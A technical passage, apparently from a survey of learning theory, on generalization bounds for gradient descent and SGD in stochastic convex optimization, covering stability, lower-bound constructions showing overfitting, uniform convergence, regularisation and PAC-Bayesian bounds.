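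Some bounds fall faster still. Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply stability to gradients instead of losses. As Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen restate the result, it assumes smooth, Lipschitz losses and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

F(w) − F(w⋆) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ),

which can hold without convexity. Under this condition an error in the gradient enters the excess loss squared. If γ now bounds the root-mean-square change in the gradient of the loss, the excess loss averaged over seeds is of order

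‖∇F_S‖²/μ + βF(w⋆) log(1/θ)/(μn) + L² log²(1/θ)/(μn²) + γ² log² n log²(1/θ)/μ,

where the first term is the mean squared training gradient at the output. The November paper drops log² n from the last term. It also lowers the required sample size from order (β/μ)² to order β/μ, and handles projection by using a measure of stationarity that vanishes at a minimiser on the edge of the domain, where the gradient itself need not.

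The bound is of order 1/n² when the training gradient is at most of order 1/n and both γ and the best population loss F(w⋆) are of order 1/n. Without the condition on F(w⋆), the 1/n² rate can fail. In the mean-estimation problem, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the sample mean has zero training gradient and gradient stability of at most 2/n. The sample mean's expected excess population loss is still V/(2n), where V is the variance of the data, so the rate is 1/n unless V shrinks as n grows.

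## Whether gradient descent really overfits as much as the bound allows

For a convex, Lipschitz loss that may have corners, the stability argument bounds the expected excess population loss of projected gradient descent by order

1/(ηT) + η√T + ηT/n,

with L = R = 1 and constants left out. The first term is optimisation error, and the other two come from the stability constant γ. In high dimensions the term η√T is real: there are problems on which full-batch descent has an excess population loss of that order. For ηT/n, the best upper and lower bounds still differ.

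### Instability without overfitting

The projected coins and the memorising table showed that a large γ does not imply a large generalization gap, and that a large gap does not imply a high population loss.

Rounding can also make γ large while the gap stays small. Suppose each data point z is a fair bit, the loss is −zw, and the computer stores w in multiples of 0.01. Without rounding, each step of full-batch descent with η = 0.01 would raise w by 0.01 times the fraction of ones in the training set. With rounding, each step raises w by 0.01 if more than half the bits are ones and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so after 100 steps from zero, w is either 1 or 0. This is another majority vote, with γ = 1 for every even n because of tied training sets, but the expected gap is only 0.002 for 10,000 bits. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* proves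 that with such rounding γ can grow in proportion to T without falling as n grows. When the data take only two values, the expected gap is still at most 2ηT/√n.

The non-smooth problem on which two runs of gradient descent end about η√T apart is similar. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) observe in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* that every minimiser of its training loss also has a low population loss. SGD is also unstable on this problem, but the classical guarantee for one pass of SGD still applies, as it does to any convex problem.

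One-pass SGD can also have a large gap and still learn. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) construct a problem in dimension of order n log n where this happens. One pass with η = 1/√n leaves the training loss a constant above its minimum, but the population loss is within order 1/√n of the best possible. SGD moves towards a vector that happens to have high loss on the early training examples but rarely does on fresh ones. The training loss is therefore higher than the population loss, so the gap is large but negative.

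### Problems on which descent reaches a bad minimiser

Proving that gradient descent overfits requires a problem where the instability leads to a model that fits the training set but fails on new data. Amir and colleagues built the first such problem. Each example is a string of d fair bits z(1), …, z(d), and the main part of the loss is Σₖ z(k)w(k)². If bit k is 0 in all n training examples, this part of the training loss does not depend on w(k), but the population loss still contains w(k)²/2. We call such a coordinate bad.

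The rest of the loss is a maximum over coordinates, as in the instability example, with a small perturbation that keeps the good coordinates from tying for the maximum. Gradient descent then takes one step of length η along each of about T bad coordinates in turn. This raises the population loss by about η²T/2, which is a constant when η = 1/√T. A refined version of the construction raises it by order η√T.

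A coordinate is bad with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so getting T bad coordinates requires a dimension d of about T·2ⁿ. The result therefore left open whether a number of examples proportional to log d is enough to prevent overfitting.

*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) reduced the dimension to a polynomial by replacing the bits with a function that Feldman introduced in 2016. Take at least 2ⁿ unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, which is possible in a dimension of order n. Each example is a random subset V that contains each vector with probability ½, and its loss is

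max{½, max over u in V of ⟨u, w⟩}.

Each vector is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^(−n), so with probability at least 63% some vector u₀ is missing from all of them. At w = u₀ the training loss is ½, its smallest possible value. A fresh subset contains u₀ half the time, and the loss is then 1, so the population loss is at least ¾.

Gradient descent started at the origin would never reach u₀, because the loss is flat within a distance of ½ from the origin. The construction therefore puts a smaller copy of the function into each of T perpendicular subspaces, where one step of order η reaches the bad region. Another term in the loss makes each step act on the next copy. The parameters in each subspace end at ηu₀/8, and together the copies raise the population loss by about η√T/64.

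Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, needs only one copy, because descent can use the same coordinates many times. With three coordinates, and in units of η, the iterates after the origin are

(1,0,0), (1,1,0), (2,0,0), (2,1,0), (2,1,1), (2,2,0), (3,1,0), (3,1,1), (3,2,0), (3,2,1).

When two neighbouring coordinates are equal and positive, a step moves η from the second to the first. Otherwise, it raises the first zero coordinate by η. Both steps are perpendicular to the current iterate, so the squared length grows by 2η² or η² each time. Descent would stop after d steps if it could only raise each coordinate once, but moving value between coordinates lets it build a staircase of coordinate values over about d³/6 steps. A run of T steps therefore needs only about T^(1/3) coordinates. Livni builds the staircase on the coordinates where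 u₀ is non-zero, which moves the parameters towards u₀.

The dimensions that give the full term η√T are:

| Source | Dimension | For n = 10,000 and T = n² |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | T·2^(n+5) + 20η²T² | over 10³⁰¹⁹ |
| *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* | 178nT + 2n² + max(1, 25η²T²) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Livni | the larger of 1032n and (136T)^(1/3) | 10⁷ |

Livni's theorem also covers smaller dimensions. For d ≥ 4096, T ≥ 10 and any n and η, there is a convex, 4-Lipschitz loss and a distribution on which full-batch descent has, with probability ½, an excess population loss of order at least

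min(d/n, 1) · min(η√T, 1).

Steps beyond about d³/136 do not count towards T in this bound. Once d is of order n + T^(1/3), the dimension no longer limits the bound, which is then η√T, capped at 1. Adding the optimisation error 1/(ηT) gives a lower bound that matches the stability guarantee for every T up to order n².

### Storing the training set in the parameters

The vector u₀ depends on the whole training set, but the gradient of one example's loss can depend only on that example and the current parameters. The constructions therefore use the first steps to record the training set in the parameters. Livni assigns a number α(z) to each possible example z and adds a tiny term to the loss that moves one additional coordinate by an amount proportional to the average of α over the training set. Livni chooses the numbers so that different training sets give different averages. After these steps,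 the parameters determine u₀, so the loss can have a gradient that leads towards it.

Gradient descent can visit only finitely many points in this construction. Livni fits a convex function to the required values and gradients at those points, so that the gradient is unique at each of them. The result therefore holds for any rule that chooses subgradients at corners, whereas the construction of Amir and colleagues depends on a particular rule.

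Livni's problem is unlike ordinary training. Each example is a subset of an exponentially large collection of vectors, so describing it takes an exponential number of bits, and a single coordinate has to encode n examples. Rounding to machine precision would erase that information. Also, with the theorem's constants, the lower bound never exceeds 0.000007. It proves that the excess loss need not vanish as n grows, but it does not predict the size of that excess.

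This effect also does not occur for the spam filter. Its loss on an email depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩, and for such linear models uniform convergence bounds the expected gap by order 1/√n for all models in the domain at once. Full-batch descent with T = n and η = 1/√n therefore reaches a population hinge loss within order 1/√n of the minimum over the domain, even though its stability bound is vacuous.

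### The number of steps that descent needs

For any step size η, 1/(ηT) + η√T is at least 2T^(−1/4), so in high dimensions full-batch descent needs order n² steps to guarantee an excess loss of order 1/√n on every convex, Lipschitz problem. Bassily and colleagues' analysis used n² steps, and no better analysis could reduce that order for full-batch descent. With T = n = 10,000, the smallest value of the expression is about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for one pass of SGD, which computes 10,000 times fewer gradients. According to *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, Amir and colleagues extended the result in a second 2021 paper to every method that uses only gradients of the full training loss.

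Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not help, although the exact minimiser of the penalised training loss reaches order 1/√n with the best λ. Amir and colleagues show that gradient descent on the penalised loss, with the usual shrinking step size, can have an excess population loss of order

1/(λ√T) + λ,

which is again at least 2T^(−1/4). Here the problem is too little training. If the penalised training loss is within Δ of its minimum, the parameters can still be about √(Δ/λ) away from the minimiser, and the population loss can be high at that distance.

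When there are fewer dimensions than examples, the size of the term is uncertain. For n = 100,000, d = 10,000 and η√T = 0.1, Livni's lower bound is the product of d/n and η√T, which is 0.01. The known upper bounds are η√T, from stability, and d/n + 1/√n, which holds for any model that nearly minimises the training loss. Both are about 0.1. Livni asks whether the lower bound or the upper bounds are closer to the truth. If the lower bound is, a small dimension and a stable step size together limit overfitting more than either does alone, and gradient descent does better than the worst minimiser of the training loss.

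### Very long runs

The term ηT/n exceeds η√T only when T is larger than n², so it matters for long runs with small steps. For example, with 10¹² steps of size 10⁻⁸ on 10,000 examples, η√T is 0.01 and ηT/n is 1.

Until recently, the only proof that projected descent overfits in such runs required about 2ⁿ steps. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove a polynomial bound. For d = 6n, η < 1 and ηT > √n, there is a convex, 1-Lipschitz problem on which projected full-batch descent has, with probability at least ½, an excess population loss of order at least

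min(√(ηT/n^1.5), 1).

Each example in the problem is a random index between 1 and 2n. The parameters consist of a message with 2n coordinates and a code with 4n. A linear term in the loss gives the message one sign at indices that occur in the training set and the other sign elsewhere. A second term is a maximum over all possible sign patterns, attained by the pattern that best matches the message. This term's gradient pushes the code towards a vector assigned to that pattern. Feldman's function, applied to the code, does not penalize this vector on the training set but does on at least half of fresh examples.

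The exponent 1.5 comes from a limit on c, the strength with which the second term pushes the code. Changing one sign in the pattern changes its match with the message by about n^(−1.5), because the match has a weight of order 1/n and each message coordinate has size of order 1/√n. The push moves the code by about cηT, and the code then adds about c²ηT to the maximum. This addition must stay below n^(−1.5), or the wrong pattern could attain the maximum. The largest allowed c is therefore about 1/√(n^1.5·ηT), which moves the code by about √(ηT/n^1.5).

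For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and capping the values at 1, the bounds are:

| ηT | Upper bound ηT/n | Lower bound √(ηT/n^1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are orders of magnitude. With the constants from the proofs, at ηT = 10,000 the lower bound is less than 0.0001 and the upper bound is 4, which is more than the range of the loss.

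Nobody knows whether the excess loss can reach a constant when ηT is of order n, or only when it is of order n^1.5. At n = 10,000, these training times differ by a factor of 100. In 2024 Livni asked whether gradient descent can learn in every dimension when ηT/n does not shrink. Burla and Livni show that it cannot once ηT reaches order n^1.5, where the training loss is so close to its minimum that their theorem on minimisers applies. The question is still open between n and n^1.5. The answer would not change the best guarantee, since both bounds equal the optimisation error 1/(ηT) at ηT = √n, where all three are 1/√n. But we would learn how much harm training past that point does.

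### Examples without projection

Without projection, a bound of order ηT/n is easy to prove. The coin example has an expected gap of exactly that size, and Nikolakakis and colleagues use a similar one. Its population loss is the same for every model, but a little curvature changes this. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, use the loss

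w²/(2ηT) + zw,

where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The population loss is w²/(2ηT), which is smallest at w = 0. Full-batch descent from 0 ends at about −0.63ηTz̄, where z̄ is the mean of the training coins, so the last iterate has an expected excess population loss of about 0.2ηT/n.

For n = ηT = 10,000 this is 0.2, but w is typically about 63 from the origin. On the domain [−1, 1], no model has an excess loss above 0.00005, so we can't use the example to draw conclusions about projected descent.

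Burla and Livni argue that it doesn't show a weakness in gradient descent either. The excess loss becomes a constant only when the parameters are at a distance of order √n. At that distance, the loss on a single example is also of order √n, so the average over n examples estimates the population loss of even one fixed model only to within about 1. No algorithm can learn reliably over a domain that large.

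### Smooth losses

For smooth losses the stability bound has no η√T term, and the effect of long training depends on whether one model can fit every example perfectly, meaning that it minimises the loss on all of them at once. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, the published version of the same work, prove lower bounds for both cases. They hold for full-batch descent and for SGD with random examples. Compared with the upper bounds for full-batch descent, they are:

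| | ηT up to order n | ηT above order n |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect fit, both bounds | 1/(ηT) + ηT/n | 1/(ηT) + ηT/n |
| Perfect fit, upper bound | 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n² | 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n² |
| Perfect fit, lower bound | 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n² | 1/(ηT) + 1/n |

With a perfect fit, n = 10,000 and ηT = 10⁸, the upper bound is about 1 and the lower bound is 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is right and long training is harmless. They prove this in one dimension, where every step, whichever example it uses, moves w closer to the best model, so the population loss never rises. The conjecture also holds, up to a factor of log³ n, for linear regression without label noise.

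Projection makes no difference when there is a perfect fit. Every example's gradient is zero at w⋆, so for η ≤ 2/β no step increases the distance from w⋆, and the parameters stay in a bounded region even without projection. However, the construction behind the ηT/n² term combines about eⁿ/√n copies of a problem in n + 1 dimensions, so its dimension is exponential in n, as in the first construction for η√T.

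The lower bound without a perfect fit relies on the one-dimensional example above, so it does not cover projected descent. Livni asked in 2024 what happens on a bounded domain when the loss is smooth and ηT/n does not shrink. Burla and Livni's theorem does not answer this, because their loss includes a maximum that makes it non-smooth. Hendrickx and Olshevsky's bound on the gap of ordinary SGD does not grow with T, which suggests that a bounded domain may limit overfitting in long training when the loss is smooth. For gradient descent, Burla and Livni still listed the smooth case as open in 2026.

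### Several passes of SGD

In its first pass, SGD cannot overfit in the way full-batch descent does, because each step uses an example that the parameters do not yet depend on. This protection ends with the first pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that from the end of the second pass onwards, SGD on a non-smooth convex loss can have an excess population loss of order

min(η√T + 1/(ηT), 1).

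With step size η = 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, the excess loss can rise from order 1/√n to a constant after one more pass. The lower bound holds with probability ½ in a dimension of about 512n. It applies to any order of the examples in each pass, and to the last iterate as well as averages. It matches the stability upper bound for up to n passes.

In the construction, the parameters relevant to the loss stay at the origin throughout the first pass while a separate coordinate records the examples. By the second pass, the record is complete and determines a bad vector u₀. Livni's staircase then moves the parameters towards u₀. If SGD draws its examples at random with replacement, it has to run until it has probably drawn every example at least once. This takes about n log n steps, or 92,000 for 10,000 examples, and the lower bound applies after a constant multiple of that.

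Smaller steps reduce overfitting but slow the optimisation. With the best step size for K passes, the worst-case excess loss is of order 2(Kn)^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples this is 0.17 after two passes, 0.11 after ten and 0.02 after 10,000, all worse than the 0.01 for a single pass. Like full-batch descent, multi-pass SGD therefore needs order n² steps to reach a worst-case loss of the same order as a single pass gives.

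People often get better models by training for several passes, so typical problems must differ from this one. Vansover-Hager and colleagues ask whether the same deterioration can occur where uniform convergence holds, as it does for the spam filter. They also leave open how fast the excess loss rises during the second pass, when stability bounds are still vacuous and the classical one-pass argument no longer applies.

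No lower bound from 2026 seems to have improved on theirs. For smooth losses, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* gives an upper bound for any number of passes. With constant momentum and a suitable step size η, the expected excess loss is of order √(F(w⋆)/n), or 1/n if F(w⋆) is below 1/n. The step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/T, so ηT stays fixed however many passes there are. The result does not cover training that continues at the same step size.

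### Descent with injected noise

None of the published lower bounds in this section applies to algorithms that add noise to their gradients, and noise can make a difference to the η√T term. Take T = n, η = 1/√n and a dimension proportional to n. If the dimension is at least 1032n, the excess population loss of noiseless full-batch descent stays above a constant on Livni's problem. As the section on noise showed, well-chosen Gaussian noise reduces the expected excess loss at these settings to order n^(−1/6) on every convex, Lipschitz problem. For large enough n, noisy descent therefore learns problems on which noiseless descent with the same step size and number of steps fails.

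Noise would also disrupt Burla and Livni's construction. For n = 10,000, most of the message coordinates are about 0.0006 in size. With ηT = 10,000 and without projection, the privacy noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ would shift each coordinate by at least 0.24, about 400 times that size. The wrong sign pattern would then usually attain the maximum. This does not prove that noisy descent avoids the term √(ηT/n^1.5), since another construction might tolerate the noise.

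In the smooth example of Zhang and colleagues, however, noise increases the expected population loss, because the loss is proportional to w² and noise adds variance to w without changing its mean. Without projection, the lower bound of order ηT/n therefore also holds for noisy gradient descent.

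## Uniform convergence and other ways to bound population loss

The overfitting problems in the previous section exist because some models in high dimensions have a low training loss and a high population loss. Uniform convergence rules such models out. It bounds the largest difference between training loss and population loss over the whole domain,

sup over w in W of |F(w) − F_S(w)|,

so it covers whatever model an algorithm returns, stable or not. For general convex losses, however, this largest difference can be of order √(d/n), which makes the bound useless once there are as many dimensions as examples. Other arguments avoid some or all of this dependence on d by using how the algorithm works.

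### Covering the domain

By Hoeffding's inequality, the training loss of a single model chosen in advance differs from its population loss by more than s with probability at most 2exp(−2ns²/B²). The domain contains infinitely many models, but under the Lipschitz condition nearby models have similar losses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues use this in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* to bound the gap for all models at once. A simple version of the argument has three steps.

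1. Choose a finite set of points so that every w in W is within a distance r of one of them. For a ball of radius R, (1 + 2R/r)^d points are enough.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each point and add up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − θ, the two losses differ by at most B√((d log(1 + 2R/r) + log(2/θ))/(2n)) at every point in the set.
3. Move from any w to the nearest point in the set. This changes the training loss and the population loss by at most Lr each, which adds 2Lr to the bound.

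Setting r = R/√n gives a bound of order LR√(d log n/n). For the spam filter's logistic loss, B, L and R are all 1. With 10,000 emails and θ = 0.01, the bound is 0.18 for 100 features and 0.54 for 1,000.

An empirical risk minimiser has excess population loss at most twice the uniform bound, because its training loss is no higher than that of w⋆ and both training losses differ from the corresponding population losses by at most the bound.

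### Why convexity does not improve the rate

The covering argument does not use convexity, and assuming that the loss is convex does not improve the rate. Feldman (2016) proved this in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, with a loss that the constructions in the previous section reuse. Each example is a random subset of a large collection of unit vectors. The loss at a vector u in the collection is 1 if the subset contains u and ½ if not, so the population loss at u is ¾. In d dimensions, the collection can have 2^(d/6) members.

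The training loss at u depends on how many of the n training subsets contain u, which behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses. Different vectors correspond to independent series of tosses. Among 2^(d/6) such series, the lowest fraction of heads is about 0.24√(d/n) below ½. At the corresponding vector, the training loss is about 0.12√(d/n) below the population loss. For n = 10,000, this gap is about 0.01 when d = 100 and 0.12 when d = 10,000.

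Feldman also showed that smoothing this loss does not remove the problem. A version made of squared terms, max{0, ⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8}², is 1-smooth, but its training loss still has a minimiser with an excess population loss of 1/128 whenever n ≤ d/6. Gradient descent with a short enough run is stable on this loss, as on every other smooth loss, so its guarantee holds even though the guarantee for all minimisers fails. The result also does not need exponentially complicated examples. If an error-correcting code replaces the random collection, d/2 different examples are enough, and a computer can evaluate each one's loss in time proportional to d.

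Without the Lipschitz condition, some minimiser of a convex loss bounded between 0 and 1 can fail for every n, even in two dimensions. Feldman shows this by spacing many points evenly around a circle and giving each a steep, narrow rise in the loss. Each example includes a random half of these rises, and with enough points on the circle, there is always a rise that no training example includes.

### Linear models

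For the spam filter, uniform convergence works in any dimension, because the loss depends on w only through the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The proof replaces the count of models with a measure of how well the models can fit random signs. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair signs. The Rademacher complexity of the domain is the expected value of

sup over w in W of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢℓ(w, zᵢ),

and the expected value of sup (F − F_S) is at most twice this. For an L-Lipschitz function of ⟨w, x⟩, a standard inequality allows us to replace the loss by L⟨w, x⟩. The supremum over a ball of radius R is then LR times the length of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ. Vectors with random signs mostly cancel, so this average has a typical length of at most 1/√n, whatever the dimension. The expected gap of any model in the domain, however the algorithm chose it, is therefore at most 2LR/√n.

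For 10,000 emails this is 0.02. With probability 99% the gap is at most 0.035, again for every number of features and every model in the domain. The covering bound for 1,000 features was 0.54, and the private filter's guarantee from stability and Chebyshev's inequality was 0.27.

Stability can still give a smaller bound on the expected gap for short runs. Its bound, L²ηT/n, is 0.0032 for the private filter, and it stays below the uniform convergence bound of 2LR/√n as long as ηT is less than 2R√n/L, which is 200 here. Uniform convergence gives the smaller bound for longer runs. It also covers the hinge loss, for which coupling gave no useful bound at these settings.

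### Every minimiser of the training loss

Uniform convergence is a stronger condition than a training algorithm needs. In Feldman's problem with n = 10,000 and d = 100, the misleading training losses are still about ¾. The minimum is ½, so no minimiser has a misleading training loss.

For a minimiser to fail, some vector has to be missing from all n training subsets. If each subset contains each vector with probability ½, this happens only when d is at least of order n. For lower dimensions, Feldman reduces this probability to 2α. The excess population loss at a missing vector is then only α, but each vector is much more likely to be missing from the whole training set. Choosing α to suit n and d gives a minimiser with an excess population loss of d/(32n), or 0.0003 for n = 10,000 and d = 100. Combined with the usual 1/√n term, this gave a lower bound of order d/n + 1/√n, which left a gap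 to the upper bound of √(d/n) from a covering argument.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) closed the gap up to logarithms in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proving that every minimiser has excess population loss of order at most d/n + 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 0.02 for n = 10,000 and d = 100, compared with 0.1 for √(d/n).

Their proof subtracts from each example's loss its linear approximation at w⋆:

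D(w, z) = ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w⋆, z) − ⟨∇ℓ(w⋆, z), w − w⋆⟩.

This quantity, the Bregman divergence, is never negative because a convex function lies above its tangents. If w⋆ is in the interior of the domain, the population gradient at w⋆ is zero, so the mean of D(w, z) over fresh examples equals the excess population loss of w.

Suppose w is a bad model with an excess of 2α. Since D is non-negative and bounded, its small mean makes its variance small too, of order α. The training average of D then falls below α with probability of order e^(−cαn) for some constant c. For a variable that could take either sign, the exponent would be of order α²n. Carmon and colleagues compare this to distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability α from one that lands heads with probability 2α, which takes about 1/α tosses. Distinguishing probabilities of ½ + α and ½ − α takes about 1/α² tosses.

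A cover of the domain has about (1/α)^d points, so no bad model has low training loss once αn exceeds a multiple of d log(1/α). This gives the term d/n. The linear part that the proof subtracted contributes the term 1/√n, because the training gradient at w⋆ is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero. When w⋆ is on the boundary of the domain, the population gradient there may be nonzero, so the proof has an additional step.

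The theorem also covers approximate minimisers, but its constants are large. For L = R = 1, its bound only becomes non-trivial when n is about 16,000 + 400d, which is 416,000 examples for 1,000 features. For non-Euclidean norms, the d/n term stays the same, and the rate for linear losses replaces 1/√n.

One can also apply uniform convergence to gradients. Li, Tang and Liu (2021), in *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*, do so for smooth losses whose population loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. They obtain an excess population loss for SGD of order

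log²(1/θ)/n² + F(w⋆) log(1/θ)/n.

The stability bounds of this form in the section on high probability assume that the loss is Lipschitz. Li and colleagues do not need this assumption, but they need n to be at least a multiple of (β/μ)²d, whereas the stability bounds' condition on n does not involve the dimension.

### A unique minimiser that fails

The origin is also a minimiser in Feldman's problem, and it has the lowest possible population loss. A sensible rule for choosing among minimisers would therefore avoid the bad one. Feldman asked whether the bad minimiser could be the only one in a dimension proportional to n. In an earlier example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the only minimiser is bad, but the dimension is exponential in n.

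Burla and Livni answered the question in February 2026 with a convex, 1-Lipschitz problem in d = 6n dimensions. With probability at least ½, its training loss has a unique minimiser, whose excess population loss does not shrink as n grows. The excess also does not shrink for any model whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. The problem is still learnable, because methods such as single-pass SGD reach an excess of order 1/√n on every convex, Lipschitz problem.

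Adding a random linear term to each example's loss does not work as a way to remove the good minimiser at the origin. The average of these terms would have to pull the parameters towards the vector that is bad for the particular training set. But linear losses obey uniform convergence in every dimension, so the average is close to its population mean, and one fixed mean cannot point to a different bad vector for each training set. Burla and Livni therefore choose the bad vector based on the training set, using the message and code described in the previous section.

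The constants in the proof are small, and its lower bound on excess loss is below 0.006, so the theorem gives little information about how badly a minimiser might do at realistic sample sizes. Every problem has some model that generalizes and whose training loss is within order 1/√n of the minimum. But for accuracies between n^(−3/2) and 1/√n (about a millionth and a hundredth when n = 10,000), nobody knows whether there is a problem on which every model of that accuracy fails to generalize.

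### Adding a penalty

Regularised empirical risk minimisation avoids these failures by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to F_S(w). As the section on the expected gap showed, the penalty's curvature keeps γ below 4L²/(λn), and the best λ gives an expected excess population loss of at most 2√2·LR/√n in any dimension.

The penalty does not restore uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with the loss ‖a ∗ (w − x)‖, where a is a string of random bits that selects some of the coordinates of w − x. Suppose x is always 0 and there are 2ⁿ coordinates. Some coordinate probably has the bit 0 in all n training examples. At the unit vector along that coordinate, the training loss is 0 and the population loss is ½. The penalty raises both by λ/2, so the difference is still ½. But the minimiser of the penalised loss is now the origin, which is the best model.

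A single penalty, with λ shrinking at the right rate, works both when x is always 0 and when x is always the first unit vector. No single limit on the length of w works in both cases, because the limit would have to shrink towards zero to exclude the bad vectors in the first case but must be at least 1 for the domain to contain the best model in the second.

The penalty also gives information about the unpenalised problem. Let ŵ be the penalised minimiser. Its expected population loss is at least F(w⋆), and it exceeds the expected training loss by at most γ. Its training loss is at most λR²/2 above the minimum. Combining these, as Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do, shows that

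F(w⋆) − E[F_S(w_S)] ≤ λR²/2 + 4L²/(λn),

which is 2√2·LR/√n for the best λ. So even when the minimiser itself is a bad model, the minimum of the training loss is on average a good estimate of the best population loss. For n = 10,000 and L = R = 1, it is too low by at most 0.028.

The drawback of the method is that a model can nearly minimise the penalised training loss and still be far from the minimiser. Keeping the resulting change in loss below LR/√n requires a penalised training loss within about 1.4LR/n^(3/2) of its minimum, or 0.0000014 in this example. Getting that close takes order n² subgradient steps on single examples, or order n passes over the data. The sum of the absolute values of the parameters, a popular alternative penalty, does not have this curvature, and Feldman shows that it leaves the bad minimisers in place.

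### One pass of SGD

SGD that uses each example only once needs neither stability nor uniform convergence. Number the examples in the order in which SGD uses them, and let wₜ be the parameters just before it uses zₜ. Following the distance from wₜ to w⋆, as in the bound on the optimisation error, shows that for every sequence of examples

(1/n) Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) ≤ (1/n) Σₜ ℓ(w⋆, zₜ) + R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

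We now take the expectation of both sides. The parameters wₜ depend only on earlier examples, so zₜ is independent of them and the expected value of ℓ(wₜ, zₜ) is E[F(wₜ)]. With η = R/(L√n), the right side becomes F(w⋆) + LR/√n. By convexity, the population loss of the averaged iterate is at most the average of the F(wₜ). Its expected excess population loss is therefore at most LR/√n, which is 0.01LR for 10,000 examples. This bound holds in any dimension and does not require the loss to be smooth.

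By the same reasoning, if the program records the loss on each email just before training on it, the average recorded loss estimates the average population loss of the iterates. With 10,000 emails and losses that have a range of 1, the population loss of the averaged filter is at most 0.015 above the recorded average with probability 99%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a martingale inequality in this way to turn a guarantee for online learning, where examples arrive one at a time, into one for population loss.

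The argument doesn't use the training loss of the final model, so that loss can be high. Koren and colleagues build a convex problem where it is. Each example is a long string of bits, nearly all of them 0, and the main part of the loss is the length of w restricted to the coordinates where the bit is 1. A small additional term makes each SGD step change, by η, a coordinate whose bit was 1 in all the earlier examples. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so no later step corrects the change.

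At the end, the i-th training example has a 1 at roughly n − i of the changed coordinates and a loss of about η√(n − i). With η = 1/√n, the average training loss is about ⅔. A fresh example rarely has a 1 at any of these coordinates, so the population loss is close to zero. The minimum of the training loss is also close to zero. This construction needs more than 2ⁿ dimensions, far more than the later construction by Vansover-Hager and colleagues described in the previous section.

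On-average stability is equivalent to a small expected gap, so single-pass SGD is not even on-average stable on this problem. Bounding the gap therefore cannot explain why SGD succeeds there.

For convex losses, a gap this large is harmless because it can occur only when the training loss is above the population loss. The population loss of single-pass SGD is on average at most LR/√n above F(w⋆), and the minimum training loss is at most 2√2·LR/√n below it. The expected population loss can therefore exceed the expected training loss by at most 3.9LR/√n. This bound relies on every example's loss being convex. When only the population loss is convex, Koren and colleagues find problems where SGD overfits, with a gap of order η²n.

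They also study SGD that draws n times at random from the training set, with replacement. Coupling gives no useful bound for this version on non-smooth losses at the standard step size, but the expected excess population loss is at most 20LR/√n for a weighted average of the iterates that favours early ones. At step t, SGD draws an example it has not used before with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n, so most early steps are like steps of a single pass. For the repeated examples, the proof uses the fact that no model can have an average training loss far below F(w⋆).

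### PAC-Bayesian and information-theoretic bounds

The covering argument pays for the logarithm of the number of models it considers. A PAC-Bayesian bound instead charges each trained model according to how surprising it is. Choose a distribution P over models before seeing the data, the prior, and let the algorithm return a random model from a distribution Q that may depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − θ, the average population loss under Q exceeds the average training loss by at most order

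B√((KL(Q, P) + log(1/θ))/n).

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) covers several versions of this inequality. If P is uniform over N models and Q always returns the same one, the divergence is log N, as in the covering argument.

When P is continuous and the algorithm returns a single vector ŵ, the divergence is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise to ŵ makes it finite. Let the noise have standard deviation ρ in each coordinate, and let P be the same Gaussian centred at the origin. Then KL(Q, P) is ‖ŵ‖²/(2ρ²), which is at most R²/(2ρ²), and with B = 2LR the gap is of order LR²/(ρ√n). The noise vector has a length of about ρ√d, so it can raise the loss by Lρ√d. With the best ρ, the two terms add up to order

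LR(d/n)^(1/4).

This is worse than √(d/n) whenever d is below n. For a linear model, however, the noise affects the loss only through its inner product with x, so it adds only Lρ. The total is then of order LR/n^(1/4), which does not depend on the dimension but is still larger than the 1/√n from Rademacher complexity.

Information-theoretic bounds use the prior that is best on average, which is the distribution of the output over all possible training sets. The expected divergence from this prior is the mutual information I between the training set and the output, and the expected gap is at most B√(I/(2n)). I can be large even when γ is small. A deterministic algorithm trained on continuous features typically has infinite mutual information, because its exact output can reveal a great deal about the data even if the differences between outputs hardly affect any loss.

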